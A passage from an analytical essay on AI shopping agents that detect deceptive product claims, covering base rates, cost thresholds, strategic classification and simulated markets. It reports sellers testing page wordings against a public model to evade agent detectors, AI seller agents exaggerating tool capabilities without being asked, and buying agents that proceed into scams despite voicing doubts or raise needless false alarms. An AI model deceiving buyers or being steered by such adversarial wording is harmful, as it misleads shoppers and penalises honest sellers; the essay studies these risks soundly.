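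This is a serious limitation for a standard of deception, which depends on how many people a claim misleads. A model might correctly predict that removing "99.97%" from the purifier page would leave fewer shoppers with a false belief, but not whether the difference was 5% or 28%. Arbel also warns that models lean towards majority views, while the FTC's rule protects a significant minority. None of the three studies asked what people believed after reading an advertisement.

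Running the simulated shoppers and the shopping agent on the same model creates another risk. When that model misreads a claim, the label will contain the same mistake, and neither training nor testing will reveal it. Arbel recommends treating simulated answers as an aid to human judgment and checking them against real surveys. To follow this advice, a developer could use models to find the claims most likely to mislead, pay for surveys on those, and keep some of the surveyed claims out of training to test the finished agent.

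### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 listings are deceptive, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the deceptive listings and 90% of the honest ones. It flags 45 of the 50 deceptive listings and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. Most of the flags are wrong even though the detector is working properly, because honest listings are 19 times as common as deceptive ones.

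To catch the same 45 deceptive listings and have nine out of ten flags be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only five honest listings. Its error rate on honest listings would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

Nobody knows the true share of deceptive listings. Mathur and colleagues found deceptive designs on 183 websites, less than 2% of the shopping sites they searched. Their search can't have found everything, and they counted websites rather than listings. But if the share of deceptive listings were that low, only about 13% of the detector's flags would be correct.

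Test sets can hide this problem because they usually contain far more deception than a real shop does. In Cai and colleagues' data, annotators judged 39.5% of the AI models' written reasoning deceptive. At that rate, about 85% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

It also matters whether the agent judges individual claims or whole pages. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of honest claims and its errors are independent, a page with six honest claims has a 47% chance of at least one false alarm. A page that gives buyers more information would then be more likely to look deceptive. A developer who labels individual claims should therefore also measure false alarms on whole pages.

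### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is deceptive, C_false the harm from a false alarm, and C_miss the harm from a miss.

- If the agent flags the claim, it makes a mistake only when the claim is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false.
- If the agent accepts the claim, it makes a mistake only when the claim is deceptive, so the expected cost is *p* × C_miss.

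Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_false is less than *p* × C_miss. Rearranging this gives the rule:

***p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

Suppose a false alarm on the purifier costs the shopper £2, because she ends up with a slightly worse machine, and a miss costs her £38. The agent should flag the claim when the probability of deception exceeds 2 / (2 + 38), or 5%. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%.

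Whether the detector is worth using depends on these costs. Across the 1,000 listings, it produces 95 false alarms and 5 misses. At £2 per false alarm and £38 per miss, these cost £380, whereas accepting every listing would cost £1,900. If each mistake costs £20 instead, using the detector costs £2,000 and accepting every listing costs £1,000. The shopper would then be better off without the detector, because with equal costs she should act only on flags that are more likely to be right than wrong, and most of this detector's flags are wrong.

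The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate, so that about one in five of the claims it rates 20% likely to be deceptive actually are. A model trained on equal numbers of deceptive and honest claims will usually give probabilities that are too high for a real market. A 50% rating from this model reflects no evidence either way, so in a market where 5% of claims are deceptive, it should fall to 5%. A 90% rating should fall to 32%, the same as the share of correct flags above. Developers can make this correction after training if they have a reasonable estimate of how common deception is.

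They also have to decide whose costs to count. The £2 is the shopper's loss from a false alarm, but an honest seller may also lose a sale. If the seller loses £8 of profit, a false alarm costs £10 in total, and the threshold rises from 5% to 21%. An agent that acts only for its principal might ignore the £8. A developer with millions of users has more reason to include it, since a mistaken rule could cut an honest shop off from all of them.

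### Discounting, verifying, telling and declining

An agent can do more than accept a claim or reject the product. The mildest option is to discount the claim, or give it less weight as evidence. If the agent ignores the purifier's "was £240" and compares £120 with the price of similar machines, it protects the shopper and does almost no harm to an honest seller. It can also discount a claim partially. If a genuine cleaning figure would make the machine worth £40 more to the shopper, and the agent thinks there is a one in four chance that the figure means nothing, it can value the claim at £30.

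The agent can also check the claim. Suppose a check costs *v* and always reveals the truth. Checking is better than accepting the claim when *p* is above *v* / C_miss, and better than rejecting it when *p* is below 1 − *v* / C_false. For the purifier, where a false alarm costs £2 and a miss costs £38, an agent that can check for 20p should do so whenever the probability of deception is between about 0.5% and 90%. Real checks are less reliable, but the calculation suggests that an agent with access to price histories and independent tests should rarely have to guess.

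*Toolflation* (2026), a simulation of a market for software tools, makes a similar recommendation. The AI sellers came to promise more than their tools delivered, and the paper advises marketplaces to check claims against what the tools do. A shopping agent can't test a purifier in a bedroom, but it can look for test results from an independent laboratory.

If the agent can't settle the matter, it can tell the principal. The message should give the evidence, for example "I found no record of this purifier selling at £240 in the last three months". A shopper who receives three warnings for every useful one will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to save warnings for claims that might change her choice. The changed-choice label is most useful for identifying these claims.

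Declining to buy is the most drastic response and needs the strongest justification, such as a checkout total the agent can't explain or a shop that seems to be impersonating another. For some risks, the agent could ask the seller for a guarantee instead. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a simulated market with seller reputations averaged about 46 deceptions per run. When the researchers added enforceable warrants, the average fell to 14, and buyers did almost twice as well. However, buyers still have to go to the trouble of claiming on a guarantee.

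Another proposal is to correct a deceptive design without first deciding whether to accuse anyone. According to Guo and colleagues, Schäfer and colleagues showed that generative models can remove some dark patterns in real time by rewriting the code of fairly simple websites. On the purifier page, this software could untick the filter subscription, hide the timer and show the full-year cost next to the price. A mistake would often do little harm, because a shopper who wants the filters can tick the box again.

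Correction is less useful for claims of fact. Rewriting "removes 99.97% of particles" can't supply the missing figure for a bedroom, and hiding a genuine delivery timer would remove information the shopper needs. The software might also change the terms she thinks she is accepting. Keeping a copy of the original page and limiting automatic changes to choices she can easily reverse would be safer.

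### What happens when agents learn to be sceptical

The best evidence on both kinds of error comes from *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *ScamWorld* rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, such as fake shops and investment schemes, and 53 legitimate ones, and tested agents running on six models. Each scam site displayed a warning sign before the agent could pay or hand over data. Without special instructions, the agents fell for 11% to 35% of the scams, depending on the model, and completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites.

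For three of the models, the researchers added a sentence to the user's request saying that some websites might be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. The rate at which agents fell for scams dropped by 24 percentage points, and the rate at which they completed legitimate tasks dropped by 3 percentage points. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common scams are. If 50 of every 1,000 websites were scams, it would prevent 12 losses and stop about 28 legitimate purchases. It would then be worthwhile if falling for a scam did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as losing a purchase, which is surely true of most fraud but perhaps not of an exaggerated discount.

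The figure for lost purchases is also uncertain. If all three models attempted all 53 legitimate sites, a drop of 3 points is about five failed tasks. The legitimate sites may have been easy to recognise, because some fake trust signals, such as invented seals, appeared only on the scam sites. Honest shops with aggressive marketing would be a harder test.

When asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had fooled them earlier, so recognising a scam was not their main difficulty. False alarms ranged from 0% to 9% across the models. In 45% of the cases where an agent fell for a scam, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Agents that continued despite expressing a concern mostly cited the user's request as justification, and sometimes treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. Two of the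 models had permission to consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 attempts.

Training an agent only to label deception might therefore change its behavior very little. The training examples should also include the right response to each claim, such as opening a price history or asking the shopper about a fee she hasn't approved.

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, tried training a sceptical buyer directly. In their simulated market, 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers, and one dishonest operator controlled several of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Karten et al. first wrote instructions for a "Skeptical Guardian", which compared each price with the usual range for the claimed quality and considered the seller's reputation. When half the sellers were fraudulent, these instructions cut the fraudsters' share of revenue by roughly 30% without reducing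 trade much.

They then trained a small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The reward combined three scores:

**0.4 × detection rate + 0.3 × buyer's surplus + 0.3 × market health**

The surplus is the value of the car minus the price paid. The buyer detected 88% of the fraudulent sellers before training and 92% after, when its rate of fraudulent purchases was 11%. Its rate of honest purchases varied between 17% and 33% during training, which Karten and colleagues interpret as caution combined with a willingness to trade. The honest-purchase rate doesn't measure false alarms, because a buyer could purchase at most one car per round and might sensibly reject an honest seller whose price was too high.

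The reward has no separate penalty for treating an honest seller as a fraud, although a buyer that refused everything would earn no surplus. The training markets also had an unusually high share of fraudulent sellers, which the researchers raised from three to about seven out of 12 as the buyer improved. That made the test harder, but it may also have taught the buyer to expect fraud from more than half of sellers. In a market where 5% of sellers are dishonest, the same habits would produce many more false alarms than useful warnings.

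Too much suspicion can be dangerous as well as wasteful. In the game *Four Bridges* (2026), one AI agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others. Among 237 agents that received honest warnings, 44% of those that expressed doubt entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. The doubt may not have caused all of the difference, because some models were both more sceptical and worse at the game. But the gap also appeared within several models, including Claude Sonnet 5, where 75% of the agents that expressed doubt entered the room, compared with 10% of the others.

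Honest sellers bear much of the cost of misplaced suspicion. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates a marketplace that penalises sellers after complaints, some of which are mistaken. Under a constant penalty, honest sellers kept 91% of their sales. When the marketplace ignored complaints below a certain level, honest sellers kept all of their sales, and the penalty still reduced fabrication by dishonest sellers.

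Shopping platforms could use a similar tolerance when agents report suspicious listings. An agent that doubts line (c) has good reason to check the price history, but the platform shouldn't lower the seller's ranking for everyone because of that doubt alone. The platform also shouldn't count a thousand reports from copies of one agent as independent complaints, since the copies may all have misread the listing in the same way.

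## Can sellers game the standard?

Once an agent is in use, sellers that lose sales when it flags their pages have a reason to find out what triggers a flag and reword their claims to avoid it. The cost-based threshold doesn't account for this, because it takes the probability of deception as given. If deceptive sellers rewrite their pages to score 0.4, a page that scores 0.4 is more likely to be deceptive than it was when the developer trained the model.

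### Ways round a known line

Sellers can often comply with a rule without changing what buyers believe. The shopkeeper who charged $10 for a pen for a few days to make "Were $10" true did this without software. If an agent flags "removes 99.97% of particles", the purifier's maker can add "up to" before the number. The FTC's window test suggests that those words would hardly affect what shoppers conclude.

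A seller can also move the misleading content somewhere the agent doesn't look. If the agent reads product descriptions closely but ignores pictures, the seller can mislead with a photograph of a spotless bedroom. The seller could also use its chat assistant or the customer reviews.

Sellers can now test product pages much more cheaply, because they can show a public model one version after another instead of testing copy on hundreds of shoppers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* describes a procedure that a seller could follow. The researchers showed an AI buyer the same eight products 200 times, shuffling their positions, and recorded how often it chose each one. They then gave a second model a screenshot and these results, and asked it to rewrite one product's description to appeal more to the buyer. They told the second model not to invent features, but a seller could leave that instruction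 out.

Such testing is also more valuable than testing on people, because copies of one model tend to misread a page in the same way. A seller can therefore afford to spend a lot on finding a wording that works, at least until the provider updates the model.

### What gaming costs honest sellers

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who can pay to change how he appears to the Jury. In one of the paper's examples, the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school, but if schools selected on it, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. In the model, acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so he will pay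 any cost below 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

Suppose a shopping agent gives every page a deception score from 0 to 1 and flags pages that score above 0.5. Sellers can make cosmetic changes that lower their score by 0.1 for every £1 spent but leave the page just as misleading. If passing is worth £2 to a seller, it can spend up to £2 to lower its score by up to 0.2. Every seller scoring up to 0.7 can then pass, though one at exactly 0.7 only breaks even.

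If the developer anticipates this, it can lower the line to 0.3. A seller at 0.7 would then give up, because it would have to spend £4 to gain £2. Only pages that started at 0.5 or below can pass, and those are the pages the developer wanted to accept. But honest sellers between 0.3 and 0.5 now have to pay to pass. One that scores 0.4 must spend £1 on changes that tell shoppers nothing. If 200 honest sellers are spread evenly over that range, they spend about £200 in total.

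*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of cost the "social burden". It proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, if an institution moves its line to be more accurate against people who game it, the cost of passing rises for those who deserve to pass. The paper recommends choosing a line between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate against it, which here means between 0.5 and 0.3. The best choice within that range depends on how much weight the developer gives to honest sellers' costs.

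The burden also falls unevenly. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of SAT scores, which wealthier American students can raise more easily because they have better access to test preparation. Similarly, a large retailer with its own testing software might pay 50p to lower a page's score by 0.1, while a small shop pays £2. With the line at 0.3, the large retailer could get a deceptive page from 0.65 to 0.3 for £1.75. The small shop would have to pay £3 to get an honest page from 0.45 to 0.3, which is more than passing is worth. The deceptive page would then pass under the stricter line, and the honest one would fail.

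These calculations assume that a seller can change its score without changing anything that matters. Developers can make that harder by relying on features that are difficult to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer can easily reword a message but defeats its purpose by removing the link to malware. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when the spammers gamed it only a little and the researchers had only rough estimates of how hard each feature was to change. On the purifier page, the seller can easily change the adjectives, but can reduce what the shopper will have paid after a year only by charging less.

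### A simulated market that adapts

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, October 2026) is the most detailed study of how sellers might respond to shopping agents. It simulates a car rental market, with language models playing 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers charged about $70 a day, less than their costs, and made up the difference with two fees described in a twenty-clause agreement. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the renter could avoid, by filling the tank. The other was a charge of up to $12 for a bundle of extras. The sellers ticked the bundle in advance, as the purifier's seller does with the filter subscription, but anyone could cancel it online before a deadline.

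Huang and Xiao gave half of the renters an assistant. In the main version, the assistant could cancel the extras itself once the renter approved. The sellers could change their daily rate and fees, move the fees to a less visible place, or make cancelling harder. To isolate the effect of these responses, Huang and Xiao ran each of 30 simulated markets several times with the same renters and random events. They let the sellers adapt in some runs and kept their behaviour fixed in others.

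When sellers could not adapt, renters with assistants spent $13.7 a day less than they would have without them. When sellers could adapt, the saving fell to $8.7. Sellers raised their daily rates by an average of $4.4 and cut their fees, which recovered about 55% of the fee income they had lost, though that figure is very uncertain. Only $5 of the remaining saving came from lower bills. The other $3.7 came from assistants making sure a car was booked, since renters without an assistant sometimes failed to book one and had to spend $120 on taxis.

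Moving money from fees to the daily rate is a fairly benign response. The assistants still saved their users money, and a higher advertised price is easier to compare than a hidden fee. Obstructing cancellation was more harmful. Assisted renters cancelled the extras in time on 97% of rentals when they could do it online, but on only 13% when the seller accepted cancellations only by phone. An agent could understand the contract and still fail to get its user out of it. Few sellers in the main simulation obstructed cancellation, but sellers did so much more often in a version where the renters didn't read the terms.

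Economists have worried that people without assistants would pay for everyone else's savings. Customers who pay hidden fees subsidise those who avoid them, so if half of the customers avoid the fees, sellers may raise the advertised price for all. A simpler model that Huang and Xiao had fitted to the renters' measured behaviour predicted that unassisted renters would pay $3.6 a day more. In the simulation they paid $0.4 more, with a confidence interval from −$0.6 to $1.3. This increase is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the interval rules out one as large as the forecast in this market. But the first ten markets alone gave an estimate of $1.7, and the effect disappeared only after Huang and Xiao added the twenty further markets they had planned.

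Unlike a field study, a simulation like this can run the same market with and without assistants, keep the sellers' behavior fixed, and show which response caused which loss. It can also reveal effects that theorists overlook, such as the value of an assistant that remembers to book the car.

We can't infer from the simulation how many dollars real shoppers would save. The simulated renters opened the small print on 82.5% of days, while in tracking studies between 0.1 and 1% of real shoppers do. Huang and Xiao had set a realism test in advance, which the renters failed because they read too much. The researchers continued under a fallback, also set in advance, and they limit their conclusions to "readers who under-execute". The results also depended on which model played the sellers. With a different model, the sellers charged no fees 87% of the time, so the assistants had much less to save.

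The sellers in this simulation also could not reword claims about their cars, so the simulation provides evidence about how sellers might use prices and obstacles against an agent, but not about how they might use language.

### Algorithms that learn to deceive

Willis argues in *Deception by Design* that sellers can deceive without intending to, whereas the discussion so far has assumed a seller who sets out to beat the agent. Companies increasingly let software design their advertisements, checkout pages and cancellation processes, and they program it to maximise profit. If deceiving customers is profitable, Willis writes, software optimised only for profit "will inevitably engage in deception".

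This could happen on the purifier page if the seller's software tests two versions of line (b). Suppose the version that mentions a sealed test chamber sells 20 purifiers per 1,000 visitors and the version that doesn't sells 26, so the software keeps the second. The software compares only sales, not what buyers believe, and the seller may never have looked at either sentence. Ordinary teamwork can have a similar effect. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, warns that the complicated process of developing an app can produce a manipulative interface that nobody intended.

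Willis writes about people as the targets, but having an agent buy for someone doesn't remove the problem, because the seller's software will learn from whichever customers it sells to. If agents make half of the purchases, the software will drift towards wording that works on both people and agents.

*Toolflation* tested something close to this with AI agents as both sellers and buyers. The researchers took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and ran every tool on every question in advance to find out which ones could answer. The sellers then rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds. They were told only to get selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration. The buyers chose a tool from the descriptions alone.

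The sellers ran on five models, and with all five they came to promise data that their tools mostly didn't deliver. With four of the models this did little harm, because buyers still chose tools that could answer their questions. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers also copied the wording of the most popular descriptions until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart. Buyers then mostly chose the first tool listed, and their success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have got by choosing at random.

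These results support Willis's main point, since sellers exaggerated without being asked to. They also suggest that "inevitably" is too strong for sellers that run on language models, because those models have learned more than how to make sales. When the researchers added one sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned, the exaggeration became mild. It got worse when the added sentence instead said that revenue depended entirely on being selected. The vendor chooses which sentence to include, and a system that only tests headlines and counts sales has nothing to restrain it from exaggerating.

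### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers have long argued about whether to control this kind of behaviour with precise rules or open standards. "Advertise a reduction only from the lowest price of the last 30 days" is a rule, and "don't mislead a reasonable consumer" is a standard. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules.

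Rules are easier to evade because a seller that knows exactly what a rule covers also knows what it leaves out. It can, for example, raise its price for five weeks before a sale. A standard such as good faith covers that trick even if nobody anticipated it. *Privately Policing Dark Patterns* (Dickinson, 2025) makes a related argument that law developed by judges case by case can respond quickly to new techniques and draw a flexible boundary between acceptable and unacceptable designs. The failure of the FTC's click-to-cancel rule gives this argument some support, although a court case is slow compared with software that can rewrite a page overnight.

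Training an agent blurs Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. A developer may label examples by their net impression, which is an open standard, but once the model is in use, how it classifies any given page is more or less fixed. A seller can test a page on the model before publishing it. In that respect, the model works like a very complicated rule that anyone can test, even though nobody can read it. Honest sellers can check that an agent will understand their pages, and dishonest sellers can check that it won't detect their deception.

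Regular retraining would restore some of the uncertainty of an open standard, because a page that passes today might fail next month. The new labels would still have to record what people would believe, because labels that recorded only what had fooled the previous model would make the standard circular again. Frequent changes are also hard on small honest shops, since an agent may suddenly distrust a page they haven't edited for a year.

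### Judging the whole impression and the intended meaning

The net-impression test is a good defence against claims worded to just barely comply with a rule. Adding "up to" or a footnote doesn't change what a shopper concludes, so an agent that judges the conclusion has no reason to change its verdict. The test also covers claims that a seller has moved into a photograph or a chat, if the agent looks at them.

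The agent has to estimate a page's net impression with a model, and a seller can look for pages on which the estimate is wrong. After enough attempts, the seller may find one that the model classifies as harmless but people take as a promise. Developers should have people review some of the pages that pass, especially those that sellers have revised many times. A seller can't tell in advance which pages the developer will choose.

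The FTC presumes that a meaning is reasonable if the seller intended it, and this could help too. But Willis points out that software has no intentions. If a machine chose the wording because it sold more purifiers, there may be no memo or email showing that anyone planned to mislead. Such records are often powerful evidence, and automated sellers will leave fewer of them.

Records of testing might partly replace them. If a seller submitted 40 versions of a page to a detector and published the first one that passed, that history is a reason to doubt the page. An honest seller might do the same after a false alarm, so the history isn't proof. The main weakness is that outsiders may never see it. The detector's provider can notice repeated tests on its own service, but not tests on a model the seller has downloaded.

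### Unpredictable checks and secrecy

An agent can also check some claims at random. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add such checks to the game between Jury and Contestant. In their model, gaming stops paying when

**chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ profit from gaming**

A seller whose page scores 0.6 when the line is 0.5 might spend £1 on a cosmetic change to gain £2, for a profit of £1. If getting caught would cost the seller a total of £10, including the lost sale, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The developer can then leave the line at 0.5, and honest sellers don't have to pay for cosmetic changes.

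Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the right amount of checking is the least that makes gaming unprofitable. Beyond that point, extra checks deter no more gaming but still flag some honest sellers by mistake. In a real market, sellers differ in how much they have to lose, so some gaming will continue even at the best level of checking.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) examines another option, which is to make the agent's decision unpredictable. Suppose the agent accepts every page that scores 0.3 or less, rejects every page that scores 0.7 or more, and accepts pages in between with a probability that falls steadily as the score rises. Lowering a score by 0.1 within that range then raises the chance of passing by 25 percentage points. That is worth 50p to the seller but costs £1, so the seller has no reason to do it. However, the agent now rejects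 an honest page at 0.4 a quarter of the time and accepts a deceptive one at 0.6 equally often. Randomising which claims the agent checks makes more sense than randomising its conclusions about them.

Some companies might prefer to keep the whole standard secret. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models a game in which the Jury doesn't publish its rule, so the Contestant estimates it from samples, for example by observing other people. A seller can do the same with a shopping agent by watching which products it buys. Secrecy also hurts honest sellers, who can't follow a standard they don't know, and makes mistakes hard to challenge.

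Hiding how often the agent checks claims doesn't obviously help either. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, sellers respond to the risk they believe they face, so a seller that underestimates a hidden risk will game more than one that knows the true figure. They acknowledge that hiding it might work in ways their model leaves out, for instance if people are especially averse to unknown risks. A sensible compromise is for the developer to publish the standard and roughly how often the agent checks claims, but not which claims the agent will check next or which examples the developer uses to test the AI model.

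### Judging outcomes and making sellers liable

Rewording a page is easier for a seller than changing what happens to its customers. Willis proposes basing the law on customers' beliefs rather than the company's messages. If customers bought something while mistaken about an important fact, a court would presume that the company that profited had caused the mistake. The company could rebut this by showing that the belief came from somewhere else. She also offers a stricter version, under which profiting from customers' confusion would be unfair whatever caused it.

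Under either version, it wouldn't matter which of a thousand personalised pages a customer had seen. An investigator could ask a sample of the purifier's buyers whether they think it removes nearly all the particles from their bedrooms and how much they expect to pay for filters. The seller would then have a reason to set its software to find the most profitable page that leaves buyers with true beliefs.

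The stricter version seems too harsh. A newspaper might wrongly report that air purifiers cure asthma, and an honest shop would profit from a mistake it had no part in and might not know about. The presumption is fairer because the shop can rebut it, although a small business may struggle to prove where its customers got an idea. If an agent bought the product, the seller will probably blame the agent for the false belief, and a court would need the agent's records to decide.

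Outcomes also arrive late and can be hard to observe. A shopper will notice an £8 monthly charge within weeks, but she may never find out how many particles the machine removes. Complaints and refund requests are a poor substitute for a survey, because a seller can reduce both by making them tedious to submit. This is less of a problem for the software tools in *Toolflation*, because the platform can see what each tool returns.

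None of these checks deters a seller that loses nothing when it fails them. If the purifier's seller plans to close next month and reopen under another name, it loses only the £2 sale if it is caught. By the rule above, the agent would have to catch it half of the time to deter it, compared with a tenth of the time for the seller with £10 to lose. Platforms could give new sellers more to lose by holding a deposit or delaying their payments.

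Heavier penalties can't fully replace detection, because some of them fall on honest sellers. Suppose an honest seller is one-fifth as likely to be found deceptive as a dishonest one. If dishonest sellers are caught 10% of the time and the penalty is £10, the honest seller has a 2% chance of losing £10. If they are caught 50% of the time and the penalty is £2, the honest seller has a 10% chance of losing £2. The expected loss is 20p in both cases, but a rare large loss may ruin a small shop that could absorb several small ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose severe penalties and few checks, while one that considers everyone's welfare will check more and punish less.

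In practice, Willis notes, agencies lack the resources to enforce the existing law, and their fines are often too small to deter sellers. A single competitor rarely gains enough to justify suing, consumers under-report deception, and fine print often blocks those who want to sue. Agents could help with reporting by saving a copy of every page and receipt, but someone still has to act on the evidence.

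### Would businesses win a technology race?

Mark Bartholomew told Bloomberg Law that shopping agents could help people avoid tricks such as "trending now" labels and prices that end in 99 cents. Rory Van Loo expects a battle between agents and "the sellers who are going to try to undermine them". Willis predicts that "if it's a tech war, the businesses are going to win", and she doesn't think consumers should have to acquire technology to fight businesses' technology.

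She has good reasons to expect this. A seller designs the page, sees the result of every experiment it runs on its customers, and needs to find only one weakness. It can also block the agent, which makes the agent's skill at detecting deception useless on that site. In 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, to stop its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon for users, and accused it of disguising the software as a human visitor.

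But the evidence doesn't show that agents are bound to lose. A provider that discovers a new trick can protect all its users with one update. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, renters with assistants kept almost two-thirds of their savings after the sellers adapted, and in *Toolflation* the buyers did about as well as before under four of the five seller models. But those sellers weren't trying very hard to defeat the buyers' agents, and a real company with more money at stake might do better.

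Willis objects to the race whoever wins it, because many people will have no agent, or only a weak one, and the law should protect them too. She would prefer something like a building code for the internet, with familiar features that work the same way everywhere, such as a recognisable cancellation button at every checkout. Sellers could do little to game such a requirement, because the button either cancels the order or doesn't. It would also help agents, which in Huang and Xiao's market could cancel almost anything except a contract that required a phone call.
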